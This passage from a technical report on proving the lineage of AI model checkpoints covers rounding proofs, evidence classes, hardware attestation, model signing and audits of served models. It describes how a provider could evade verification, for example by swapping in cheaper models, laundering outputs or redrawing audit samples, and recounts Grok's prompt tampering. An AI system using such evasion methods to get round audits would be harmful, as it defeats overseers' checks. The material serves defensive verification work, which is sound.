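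Quantization mostly avoids this problem. A 16-bit floating-point weight is exactly a whole number times a power of two. The rounding check involves only one weight, one code and one scale, so there is no long sum whose order could matter. The company could therefore prove that W4 is the correct rounding of the real W3, even without proving how W3 was produced.

### Correct conversions that change behaviour

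A conversion can follow its declared procedure exactly and still damage the model. The early evidence was reassuring. Balan and colleagues cite image classifiers whose accuracy changed by only 0.01 percent when researchers converted them for proofs of inference. Larger language models can react very differently. Yoon and colleagues simulated the conversion for nine language models, replacing functions such as softmax with tables of 65,536 entries. GPT-2 Small was practically unaffected, but four larger models were not:

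| Model | Perplexity after conversion, relative to exact functions | The same with one finer table |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1,127 times | 1.000 times |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1,497 times | 0.999 times |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 32 times | 1.000 times |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 131 times | 1.001 times |

The cause was a function that rescales the model's intermediate values. In one layer of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the function's inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring table entries were almost 1 apart, and 66 percent of the inputs mapped to the entry for zero. A table with 256 times as many entries solved the problem. A proof using the smaller table would have been just as valid, because every lookup would have been correct.

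Rounding the weights did less harm than rounding the intermediate values the model calculates from them. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times its original level, while 8-bit intermediate values raised it more than tenfold for most models. These tests don't show how well a 4-bit file such as W4 would work. Liu and Tsai also cite a study that ran 327 published GGUF files and found unnoticed defects in official versions. Someone can also prepare a model to misbehave only after honest quantization.

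The company could use Liang and colleagues' outcome proof, which can compare two committed checkpoints, to prove how much worse W4 predicts a chosen set of texts than W3 does. An average over many texts can still hide changes in individual answers. Safety tests and benchmark scores for W3 therefore don't carry over to W4, and the record should attach each result to the checkpoint that produced it.

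## How should a record show stages that are proved, attested or only claimed?

Few lineage records will have a proof for every edge. Nobody has proved the pretraining of a large language model, and a laboratory that released W0 two years ago may have deleted the saved states it would need to prove that training now. The record therefore has to show what kind of evidence supports each edge, so that readers don't mistake a signed statement for a proof.

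### Six classes of evidence

| Class | What supports the edge | What the reader has to trust | How the edge could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | a cryptographic proof of the whole stage | the proof system and the commitments | the proof system or its software has a flaw |
| Spot-checked | proofs or reruns of randomly selected parts | the same, and that the company could not predict the selection | nobody selected the false parts |
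| Attested | a report signed by a processor | the chip, its maker and the program it ran | someone extracts the chip's key, or the program has a bug |
| Claimed | a signed statement | the signer | the signer is lying or mistaken, or someone stole the key |
| Inferred | a statistical comparison of weights or behaviour | that the test's error rates apply to this model | the resemblance is a coincidence, or someone disguised the model |
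| Unknown | nothing | nothing | the record makes no assertion |

The classes don't form a strict ranking. An independent test with a one percent error rate may be more convincing than the company's own statement, but the company can name the data and settings in its statement, which the test can't recover.

An edge can also need more than one label. For example, a proof of supervised fine-tuning covers the weight updates, but the company's signature may be the only support for the statement that its staff wrote the example answers.

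### A gap in the middle

Suppose the company proves supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but only signs a statement about the preference training between them. The first proof shows that W1 came from W0, and the last shows that W3 came from whatever weights C2 commits to, but neither connects C1 to C2. The company could commit to a competitor's model as C2 and run genuine reinforcement learning from there. Both proofs would be valid even though W3 did not descend from W0.

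Each proof is therefore conditional on its input commitment, and proving more stages after the gap doesn't close the gap. The company can still close it later if it kept W1, the data, the settings and the random numbers. C1 and C2 are already fixed, so a proof made a year later connects them as well as one made at the time.

### The running example, edge by edge

The record below is optimistic. It assumes that the company used low-rank adaptation for supervised fine-tuning, because no published measurement covers a full update of 8 billion weights. It also assumes that somebody has built the missing proof for 4-bit rounding.

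| Edge | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| random numbers → W0 | the laboratory's signed description of pretraining | claimed |
| teacher model → example answers D1 | proofs of inference for 300 randomly selected answers | spot-checked |
| W0 and D1 → W1 | proof of every fine-tuning step | proved |
| human judges → answer pairs D2 | none | unknown |
| W1 and D2 → W2 | the company's signed statement | claimed |
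| public model → reward model R | a lineage test on the two files | inferred |
| W2 and R → W3 | a report signed by the training hardware | attested |
| W3 → W4 | proof of rounding | proved |

What a reader can conclude depends on which edges a claim needs:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The company made W1 by training W0 on D1. | yes, proved |
| W4 is W3 rounded to 4 bits. | yes, proved |
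| The named teacher wrote at least 99 percent of D1. | yes, with 95 percent confidence |
| W3 came from W2 through the declared procedure. | yes, if the hardware and its program are sound |
| W4 descends from W0. | only on the company's word, because of preference training |
| People judged the pairs in D2. | no evidence |

### One grade or separate answers

The simplest summary gives the whole record the grade of its weakest edge. Here that grade is "unknown", because of D2. A buyer who compares twenty models may not have time to read twenty graphs, and purchasing software needs a single value it can test against a threshold. A company also can't raise this grade by proving only the easy stages. The weakest edge is the right measure for a claim that depends on every edge.

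Grading a whole record by its weakest stage would give nearly every record the same low grade. A company that spent weeks proving its fine-tuning would score no better than one that proved nothing, if both started from the same unproved base. A single grade also requires ranking the classes of evidence, and it isn't obvious whether a spot check should rank above an attestation.

A record could instead answer each question separately, using only the edges that question depends on. This takes longer to read, and a company could advertise the flattering answers and omit the rest, so an auditor or standards body should decide which questions the record must answer. Separate answers then seem clearly better, provided each is given with its weakest edge. For example, an answer might read "W4's descent from W0 is only claimed, because the preference training stage is only claimed."

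Separate answers are also useful because the industry expects evidence to be uneven. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of maturity: signed files, signatures that link models to their parents, and structured statements that software can check against a policy. The group expects organizations at different levels to exchange models, and recommends supporting partial verification when an earlier supplier provides too little detail.

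### What a spot check can support

If an auditor selects each training step with probability q, and checking a false step always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a run contains 50 false steps, an auditor who checks 1 percent of all steps has a 39.5 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance is 95 percent if there are 300 false steps, but only 1 percent if there is just one. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single false step, the auditor would have to check 95 percent of the run.

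A single false step is the most important case for lineage because it is enough to swap in a competitor's weights, as with the pretraining audits described earlier. The record should include q, who selected the steps, and when they were selected.

A limit on how far the weights may move in any one step would make spot checks more useful. If the distance to the competitor's weights were 100 times the limit, the developer would need at least 100 false steps, and the same 1 percent audit would catch at least one with a probability of 63 percent. The developer would have to prove that every step stayed within the limit, but not the training calculation itself.

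### Proofs that limit a change

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) introduces proofs that the difference between two committed models has a limited size, a limited rank or a limited number of nonzero entries. The proofs don't show how the difference arose.

The rank proof uses the fact that a matrix of rank r is the sum of r products, each of one column and one row. Take the difference matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), which has rank 1. As a polynomial it is

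2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The prover commits to the factors before a point is chosen at random. At X = 5 and Y = 7, for example, both sides equal 255. If the 6 were a 7, the matrix would have rank 2 and no such pair of factors would exist, so any factors committed in advance would almost certainly fail at a random point. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the chance that false factors pass is below 2^−243.

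The company could partly fill the gap at preference training by proving that each matrix in W2 − W1 has rank 8 or less. W2 then can't be an unrelated competitor's model, because the difference between two separately trained models would normally have a much higher rank. The proof doesn't show which data the company used or which model came first. It also doesn't help if the company updated all the weights freely, and rounding them afterwards usually raises the rank. A low-rank change can still do harm, as Shang, Yu and Chen acknowledge when they recommend combining their proofs with tests of the model's behaviour.

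The paper tests the method on GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The combined proof was 1.7 megabytes and took 6.2 minutes to generate, but the prototype only simulated the polynomial commitments, so a real implementation may perform differently. The limit on update size looks weaker than the paper reports. It rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times too large, but with the stated threshold and 40 random checks, it should have rejected only about one in eight.

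### How hardware attests a training run

An attesting processor signs a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement. For the reinforcement learning stage, the program would run in protected memory, read W2 and the training inputs, check them against the published commitments, train, and commit to W3. The processor would then sign a report containing the measurement and a hash of all these commitments and the settings. Here, C2 is the reference to the parent.

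A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement against the published program, and the commitments against the record. A report with only the measurement would show that the right program ran, but not which weights went in or came out. Training on many GPUs is harder to attest because the protection has to cover every chip that takes part and the connections between them.

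The research system Laminator uses hardware to sign such reports, which it calls property cards. Akgül and colleagues offer property cards as an optional supplement to their training proofs, but argue that trusted hardware alone can't prove which data a company used or whether the updates followed the policy. That is true if the hardware attests only to which program ran. If the program also hashes its inputs, less is left unproved, but the reader then has to trust that the program has no bugs and that nobody interfered with the chip.

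### Signed metadata and how it names parents

Signatures are much more mature in practice than proofs. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a benchmark score. If a claim turns out to be false, readers can stop trusting the signer. This works for established companies that want to keep their reputation, but less well for an anonymous uploader who can come back under a new name.

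The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Publishers can use an ordinary key, a certificate, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the service checks the identity of a developer or automated process and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

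An OMS signature shows who signed which files but doesn't by itself show what the signer made them from. When OMS appeared in June 2025, software did not yet support its section for additional information, and Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources among the details they hoped to add. The manifest contains file hashes, while training proofs use weight commitments, so a lineage record needs both and some way to show that they refer to the same weights.

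Two projects from ordinary software security, in-toto and SLSA, can supply the missing reference to a parent. in-toto defines a format for signed statements. Each statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, defines a predicate for how a file was built and from which inputs. In the running example, the subject would be W2, and the predicate would list the hashes of W1 and D2. A reader could use W1's hash to find the statement about W1, and so on back to W0. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean, notes that OMS signatures, SLSA statements and lists of a model's components can all use the in-toto format.

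The media standard C2PA calls the parents "ingredients". According to Balan and colleagues, each file has a signed manifest that names its sources, and if the sources have manifests too, the manifests form a graph. A manifest can be tied to its file by a hash, which stops matching after any edit, or by a fingerprint or watermark meant to survive editing. In a model's record, a tie by fingerprint or watermark would count as inferred. Atlas, a research project at Intel, applies C2PA manifests to models. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this as an alternative to the in-toto format, though one with more features than a model signature needs.

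| Format or software | State and adoption |
|---|---|
| OMS signatures | NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025; OpenSSF also reports integration with Google's Kaggle |
| OMS software library | version 1.1.1 came out in October 2025, still labelled alpha |
| in-toto statements | in use since 2024 or early 2025 at the software registries Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central |
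| C2PA manifests | in cameras, editing software and image generators; for models, mainly research |

The dates come from NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Most of this adoption concerns who published a file, so it doesn't mean that publishers routinely sign statements about how they trained it.

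### Evidence recovered afterwards

If a developer kept no record, somebody else can still look for traces of descent in the finished model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference, compare a suspected child with its alleged parent. They construct a third model by calculating

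third model = initial weights + parent − child,

where the initial weights are those from which the parent's own training started. In the toy lineage, with initial weights of (0, 1), a parent of (2, 5) and a child of (3, 3), the third model is (−1, 3). It represents what fine-tuning removed or changed, so its responses combined with the child's should resemble the parent's.

For language models, the test collects five responses from each of the three models to 300 questions. The researchers trained a small neural network on known families of models to combine the child's responses with the third model's and score their similarity to the parent's. Direct parents generally score above 0.7 and unrelated models below 0.2. For the image classifiers, Shang and colleagues set the threshold for accepting a lineage at 0.3, which is low enough to include grandparents.

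| Models tested | True descendants recognized | Unrelated pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 97 percent | 2 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families | 98 to 99 percent | 1 to 3 percent |

These results are good for a disputed pair of models, but less so for a search through many. Suppose an owner tests 1,001 models, one of which is a true descendant. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models, it would also flag about ten of those, so any one flagged model would probably be unrelated.

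Deliberate disguise makes the test less reliable. When the researchers distilled stolen image classifiers into a different architecture, the test recognized 76 percent of the best copies and 36 percent of the worst. Heavy pruning also hid the lineage of language models, though it damaged the models. The paper includes a theorem that only true descendants satisfy the relation between the three models, but its proof assumes that unrelated models lack the necessary structure, so the evidence for the test's reliability comes from the measured error rates.

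The test also needs the weights of both models and the parent's initial weights. Because Llama 3.1's initial weights are not public, Shang and colleagues used the released Llama 3.1 in their place and tested models descended from it. To run the test as designed on Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, an expert would need Cursor's secret weights and the initial weights from which Moonshot began pretraining. A court might be able to obtain Cursor's weights, though perhaps not Moonshot's initial weights.

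IPGuard, an older test for image classifiers, needs only the suspected model's answers. The owner finds images on the border between two categories, where separately trained models tend to disagree, and counts how often the suspected model gives the same answers as the original. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, IPGuard recognized only 11 to 20 percent of true descendants and wrongly accepted 11 to 20 percent of unrelated pairs, so a match was almost no evidence of descent. Its designers assumed that fine-tuning leaves those borders mostly in place, which fails when the developer trains the model for a substantially different task. This was only one black-box test, evaluated by a rival team, and tests designed for language models may do better. But the result shows why a record should always name the test behind an inferred edge and the kinds of change on which somebody has measured that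 test.

### Public logs

Dates in a lineage record are only useful if the company can't rewrite them. A transparency log is a public list to which the operator can only add entries, usually stored as a Merkle tree whose root the operator signs at regular intervals. In a log with a billion entries, 30 hashes can prove that an entry is included, and a similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. If someone inserted an entry into last year's part of the log, last year's root would no longer match the copies that others had saved.

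A log entry shows that a commitment existed by a certain date, but not when the company trained the model. To show that a training plan is no older than a given date, the company can include a beacon value from that date in the plan.

Logs can also expose forks, such as when the company signs one W2 for its customers and another for its auditor under the same name. Anyone who looks up the name can see both entries. This works only if customers and auditors reject models without a log entry, because a branch that the company never registers doesn't appear in the log. The log's operator could also show different people different versions of the log, so independent parties have to save the signed roots and compare them.

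Sigstore records signatures and certificates in such a log so that a rogue insider can't secretly publish a model in the company's name, as long as someone at the company watches the log. The Coalition for Secure AI also points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing it at both points. If the model doesn't change in between, both signatures should cover the same hash.

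### When evidence fails later

The company should never delete a statement or proof that turns out to be wrong. It should add a notice to the log, and software can then follow the graph forward from the affected edge and recalculate every answer that depends on it. The size of the damage depends on what failed:

| What failed | What it affects | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A signer withdraws a statement | the edges that rest on it | other evidence for the same edges |
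| Someone steals a signing key | signatures made after the theft; earlier ones too if no log fixes their dates | sign again with a new key |
| Researchers break a proof system | every edge proved with it, whatever its date, since someone may have known the flaw earlier | prove the same commitments again with another system |
| Researchers break a commitment scheme | every boundary that uses it | rely on a second, different commitment, if the company logged one before the break |
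| A chip turns out to be insecure | the edges it attested | repeat the training on other hardware, if it gives identical weights |

With recursive composition, a broken proof system affects more of the record. If one final proof covers four stages and the first stage used a broken proof system, the final proof no longer guarantees the whole path. If each stage has a separate proof, the company has to replace only the first proof.

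An edge can remain true after a withdrawal. If the owner of some training texts revokes a licence, the company still trained W1 on them, so the edge should keep its label. The notice should still reach every descendant, because the owners of those models may have to act on it.

In the running example, suppose the company withdraws its statement about preference training. W1 is unaffected because it came earlier. The proof that W4 is a correct rounding of W3 and the hardware's report on how W3 came from W2 both remain valid. But the status of W4's descent from W0 changes from "claimed" to "unknown", as it does for every model that other developers have since built from W4.

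## How can a user check that a service runs the final checkpoint?

The record in the running example ends at W4, the 4-bit file. A customer who queries the serving endpoint gets back text that doesn't identify the weights that produced it. The company could therefore publish a valid record for W4 but answer queries with a smaller model. Balan and colleagues found this gap in Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, which proves that a developer removed someone's data from a model but not that the developer deployed the new version.

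A proof of training and a proof of inference each show only that some model exists, so they must share a weight commitment to show that it is the same model. A user therefore needs evidence linking each answer to C4, the last commitment in the record. That evidence can be a proof of inference, a report from attested hardware, or a comparison with the output W4 would produce.

### One hash in two proofs

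An early example of this link is ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024. The trainer commits to each training example and uses public randomness to fix the training order. The trainer then proves the training one batch at a time, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

After training, a user can send the trainer any function of the data and weights. The trainer computes it and returns the result with a second proof, which also hashes the weights. If this hash matches the one from training, the result came from the trained model. If the function runs the model on a given input, the second proof is a proof of inference.

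One audit checked whether the operator of a small film recommendation model had ranked a film lower than the model's scores implied. Estimating the film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The audit cost this little because it reused the training proof.

The other models were image classifiers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained them in full but only estimated the cost of proving the full runs. On three image datasets, the fixed-point arithmetic used in both proofs lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

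### Proofs of inference for language models

For a language model, the public part of the statement usually includes the request, the answer, the architecture and the weight commitment. The proof shows that the committed weights produce this answer. The company can send the answer at once and the proof later.

Until recently, such proofs covered only fairly small models. In 2024, the zkLLM system reached 13 billion weights, and in 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) handled GPT-2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves answers from a model with 32 billion weights. The paper also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system, which covers a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used to calculate each token.

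| System | Largest model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds on a CPU | yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one GPU | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | no |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 | yes |

Most of these figures come from the systems' own developers, and outsiders have rarely checked them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and measured 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a published benchmark on a model with 0.27 billion weights and got 57.1 tokens per minute, 11 percent below the reported rate.

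Solberg reports that generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers the whole reply, including the random draws and the point where the model stopped. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. The company in the running example could therefore give such proofs to an auditor who is already allowed to see W4, but not to the public.

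FlashProve does hide the weights. Solberg, who describes a competing system, says that FlashProve's proofs by default check only one token, the most likely next token. They don't check random sampling, and they treat a reply that the provider cut short as complete. One weight commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million proofs in batches of 24. A busy service that reached this limit would have to publish a new commitment, and the record would need an equality proof linking it to the old one.

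Commercial use is only beginning. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced a proof service in August 2026, with a 16,000-token limit and single-GPU results that it called alpha.

### The model in the proof and the model in the record

Sable proves that answers came from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. On a standard text collection, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. For two other models, converting to whole numbers changed scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by less than 2 points.

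A Sable proof commits to the converted weights, so the lineage record needs another stage between the trained checkpoint and the served one. The conversion program always gives the same result, so anyone can repeat the conversion for an open model. For a secret model, the company would have to prove the conversion, much like the quantization in the previous stage.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion. The provider commits to the weights it serves and runs its software in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Afterwards, the provider proves randomly selected pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work 6.6-fold. Song, an independent researcher, has proved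 complete replies from a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took about 100 times as long as producing them. He suggests proving only about 1 percent of replies.

### Hidden weights and declared size

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) finds that a provider can produce a valid proof of inference over hidden weights even when those weights need less computation than the model's declared size implies. This is possible because the proof only ties the answer to the weights the provider committed to. The attack does not apply to services that tie the commitment to a known reference model.

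A proved lineage can tie C4 to the declared training. If proved stages lead from a public W0 all the way to C4, the company could not simply have chosen the weights in C4. Any gap in the proved stages makes that possible again, and if W0 is closed, readers also have to rely on its developer's word.

### Attested serving

Hardware can attest a running service the same way it attests a training run. If the program hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the report, a user can compare it with the file hash of W4 in the record.

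The report also has to be tied to the user's session. Otherwise the company could show a genuine report from one machine and send the question to another. To prevent this, the program creates a key pair inside protected memory and puts the public key in the report. The user's device encrypts the question with that key, so only the attested program can read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones and Macs, is a deployed service of this kind. The device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log.

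Attestation slows a service down far less than proving does. NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs offer protected execution, and Song cites measurements on the H100 in which protected execution reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one. The method requires support from the chip, which Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium lack, according to Song.

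The hardware has weaknesses, however. Gong and colleagues cite six studies of attacks on such protection, all involving Intel processors. In one, SGAxe (2020), researchers extracted the key the processor uses to sign its reports. Anyone who has that key can sign a report about a program that never ran. These weaknesses matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under suspicion runs the machines and may have unlimited physical access to them.

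### Recomputing answers

An auditor who has W4 can check an answer by running the model again. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the finished text through W4 and compares the fingerprints, allowing for some differences between GPUs. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once. *TOPLOC* reports that in its tests the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

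A provider could still write the text with a cheaper model and then run W4 over it to get genuine intermediate values, which Song calls laundering. To catch this, the auditor must also check that each token follows from W4's probabilities and a random seed that the provider could not choose. DiFR compares either answers made with the same seed or compressed intermediate values. Song reports that in more than 99.9 percent of pairs of one honest and one 4-bit quantized sample, DiFR scores the quantized one as more suspicious. SVIP, which trains a small network to recognize a model's intermediate values, misses fewer than 5 percent of substitutes and raises false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of honest cases.

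The auditor has to compare the service against W4, not W3. Otherwise, a test sensitive enough to detect 4-bit rounding would wrongly flag a company that openly serves the 4-bit file.

### Tests that need only the text

Customers without access to the weights can compare many answers from the endpoint with reference answers from the claimed model. The reference answers must come from someone they trust. Song cites findings that one such method, model equality testing, fails when a provider substitutes another model for 20 percent or fewer of the answers.

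Partial substitution is hard to detect. Suppose W4 answers "yes" to a certain question 60 percent of the time, and the substitute does so 50 percent of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, a customer who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm needs about 265 answers to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, the share of "yes" answers falls from 60 to 58 percent, and the customer needs about 6,500 answers. A quantized copy of W4 would often differ by less than this. Combining many questions helps, but a provider who recognizes the test questions can answer them with W4.

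### An audit of sixty answers

A provider who substitutes another model for some of its answers is easier to catch if an auditor can check individual answers. The company first hashes every request and answer of the day, together with the settings and seeds, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over them. A randomness beacon then selects 60 answers, and the company proves them or lets the auditor recompute them. If 5 percent of all answers came from another model, the spot-check formula gives

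1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

so the audit catches at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, provided that the check always recognizes a false answer. At Sable's speed and price, proving 60 requests of 4,096 tokens would take an hour and a half on one GPU and cost $3.84. Rarer substitution takes more work to catch:

| Share of answers from another model | Answers to check for a 95 percent chance | Cost at 6.4 cents each |
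|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | $3.78 |
| 1 percent | 299 | $19 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | $192 |

The company must commit to its log of answers before it learns which requests the auditor will check. If it knew the selection before answering, it could use W4 for those requests and the cheaper model for the rest. If it learned the selection after answering but before committing, it could run W4 on the 60 selected requests and put the new answers in the log.

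The company must not be able to repeat the draw, as with training seeds. A random set of 60 answers misses every substitution 4.6 percent of the time, so a company that could redraw would need about 22 attempts on average to find a set with no substituted answers. Song describes this problem in a system that proves a few sampled parts of each calculation. Without an outside source of randomness, the system's prover could search for a favorable selection in 12.5 milliseconds.

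A commitment to the log also doesn't show that the log is accurate. The company could send a customer an answer from the cheaper model and log one from W4. Customers should receive signed answers and check that the log contains the same text. If the texts differ, the customer can use the signed answer as evidence that the company's log is false.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses the same order within a single answer. The provider first commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals randomly chosen paths through the network, which take 12 milliseconds to check. This method is far faster than zkLLM, but it leaves most of the calculation unchecked and requires the provider to reveal the weights along each path.

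### When the served model keeps changing

A successful check covers only the answers examined. Song lists several ways for a provider to save money afterwards, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, lowering the precision, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. A test run when demand is low may therefore miss a smaller model used at busier times.

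The company may change the deployed model for ordinary reasons. It may replace W4 to fix a fault without announcing it, test a new version in one region first, or load a different low-rank adapter for each customer. A record with a single final checkpoint can't describe such a service. The record should list every checkpoint the endpoint may use, with dates and regions, and each answer should include the commitment of the model that produced it, including any adapter. The company can then route requests among several models openly, and users can look up the lineage of the model that produced their answer.

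The audit must also sample from the part of the service where the model might differ. Suppose the company sends a million answers a day, 200 of them to one hospital, and uses the cheaper model only for the hospital. A random sample of 60 from the whole log would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the hospital's answers. The hospital should draw 60 from its own 200, and an auditor interested in regional differences should sample each region separately.

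## Which parts of a deployed system does a weight lineage leave out?

A customer who has confirmed that W4 produced an answer still doesn't know whether the company placed instructions before the question, filtered the reply or changed how the program draws each token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards are all outside the weights, both products have the same weight lineage.

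### What else shapes an answer

| Component | How it can change an answer | Can it be hashed, attested or only described? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | sets the model's role, tone and forbidden topics | hashed and attested |
| Tokenizer and chat template | split the text into tokens and arrange instructions, history and question into one input | hashed and attested |
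| Input and output classifiers | block a request, cut off a reply or send the request to another model | hashed and attested, including their thresholds |
| Sampling settings | make unlikely tokens rarer or more common | hashed and attested, or stated with each answer |
| Activation steering | adds chosen numbers to the model's intermediate values | hashed and attested |
| Serving software | does the arithmetic, picks the tokens and routes requests | hashed and attested |
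| Retrieval sources | add documents to the input | hashed if the collection is fixed; otherwise logged |
| Memory | adds or removes material from earlier conversations | the rule can be hashed, the content only logged |
| Tools and permissions | determine what the model can look up or do | the list and permissions can be hashed; another company's tool can only be described |

One sampling setting, the temperature T, raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.

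Steering can reverse an answer without changing the weights. Suppose a model's last intermediate values are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and the model uses them directly as scores. "Yes" then has a probability of e² / (e² + e), or 73 percent. If the company subtracts 2 from the first value, the probability falls to 27 percent. The weights on the server still match C4, so hashing them would not detect the change, but a proof of inference for the unsteered model would fail.

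A prompt can be a template whose text depends on settings. xAI publishes the prompts for its chatbot Grok in this form, and a copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) has lines about web search and memory that appear only when those features are on. A hash of the template therefore doesn't establish what text the model received, so the record also needs the settings or a hash of the finished text.

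### Grok's prompt, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters, such as why business software is hard to replace, could get a reply about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

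xAI called the change unauthorized and said that it had circumvented the company's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain exactly what the new text was.

On this account, the final commitment in a weight lineage would have been the same before and after 3:15, and every proof would still have been valid. A log of prompt hashes would have shown the change, but not whether anyone had approved it. To enforce approval, the server would have to reject any prompt that lacks, say, two reviewers' signatures.

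Publishing the prompts did not establish what Grok was running either. On July 7, an update to other code brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed three lines of instructions, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). NDTV reported that xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that one of those lines had never appeared in the published prompts, and recommends that xAI update the public copy automatically with every deployment. A commitment should likewise cover the text the server actually sends to the model.

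### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | began August 5; fix deployed September 4 and fully rolled out by September 18 | some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs |
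| Misconfigured servers | August 25 to September 2 | unsuitable tokens sometimes got a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer |
| Faulty token selection | began August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates); rolled back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12 | the most probable token sometimes disappeared |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others.

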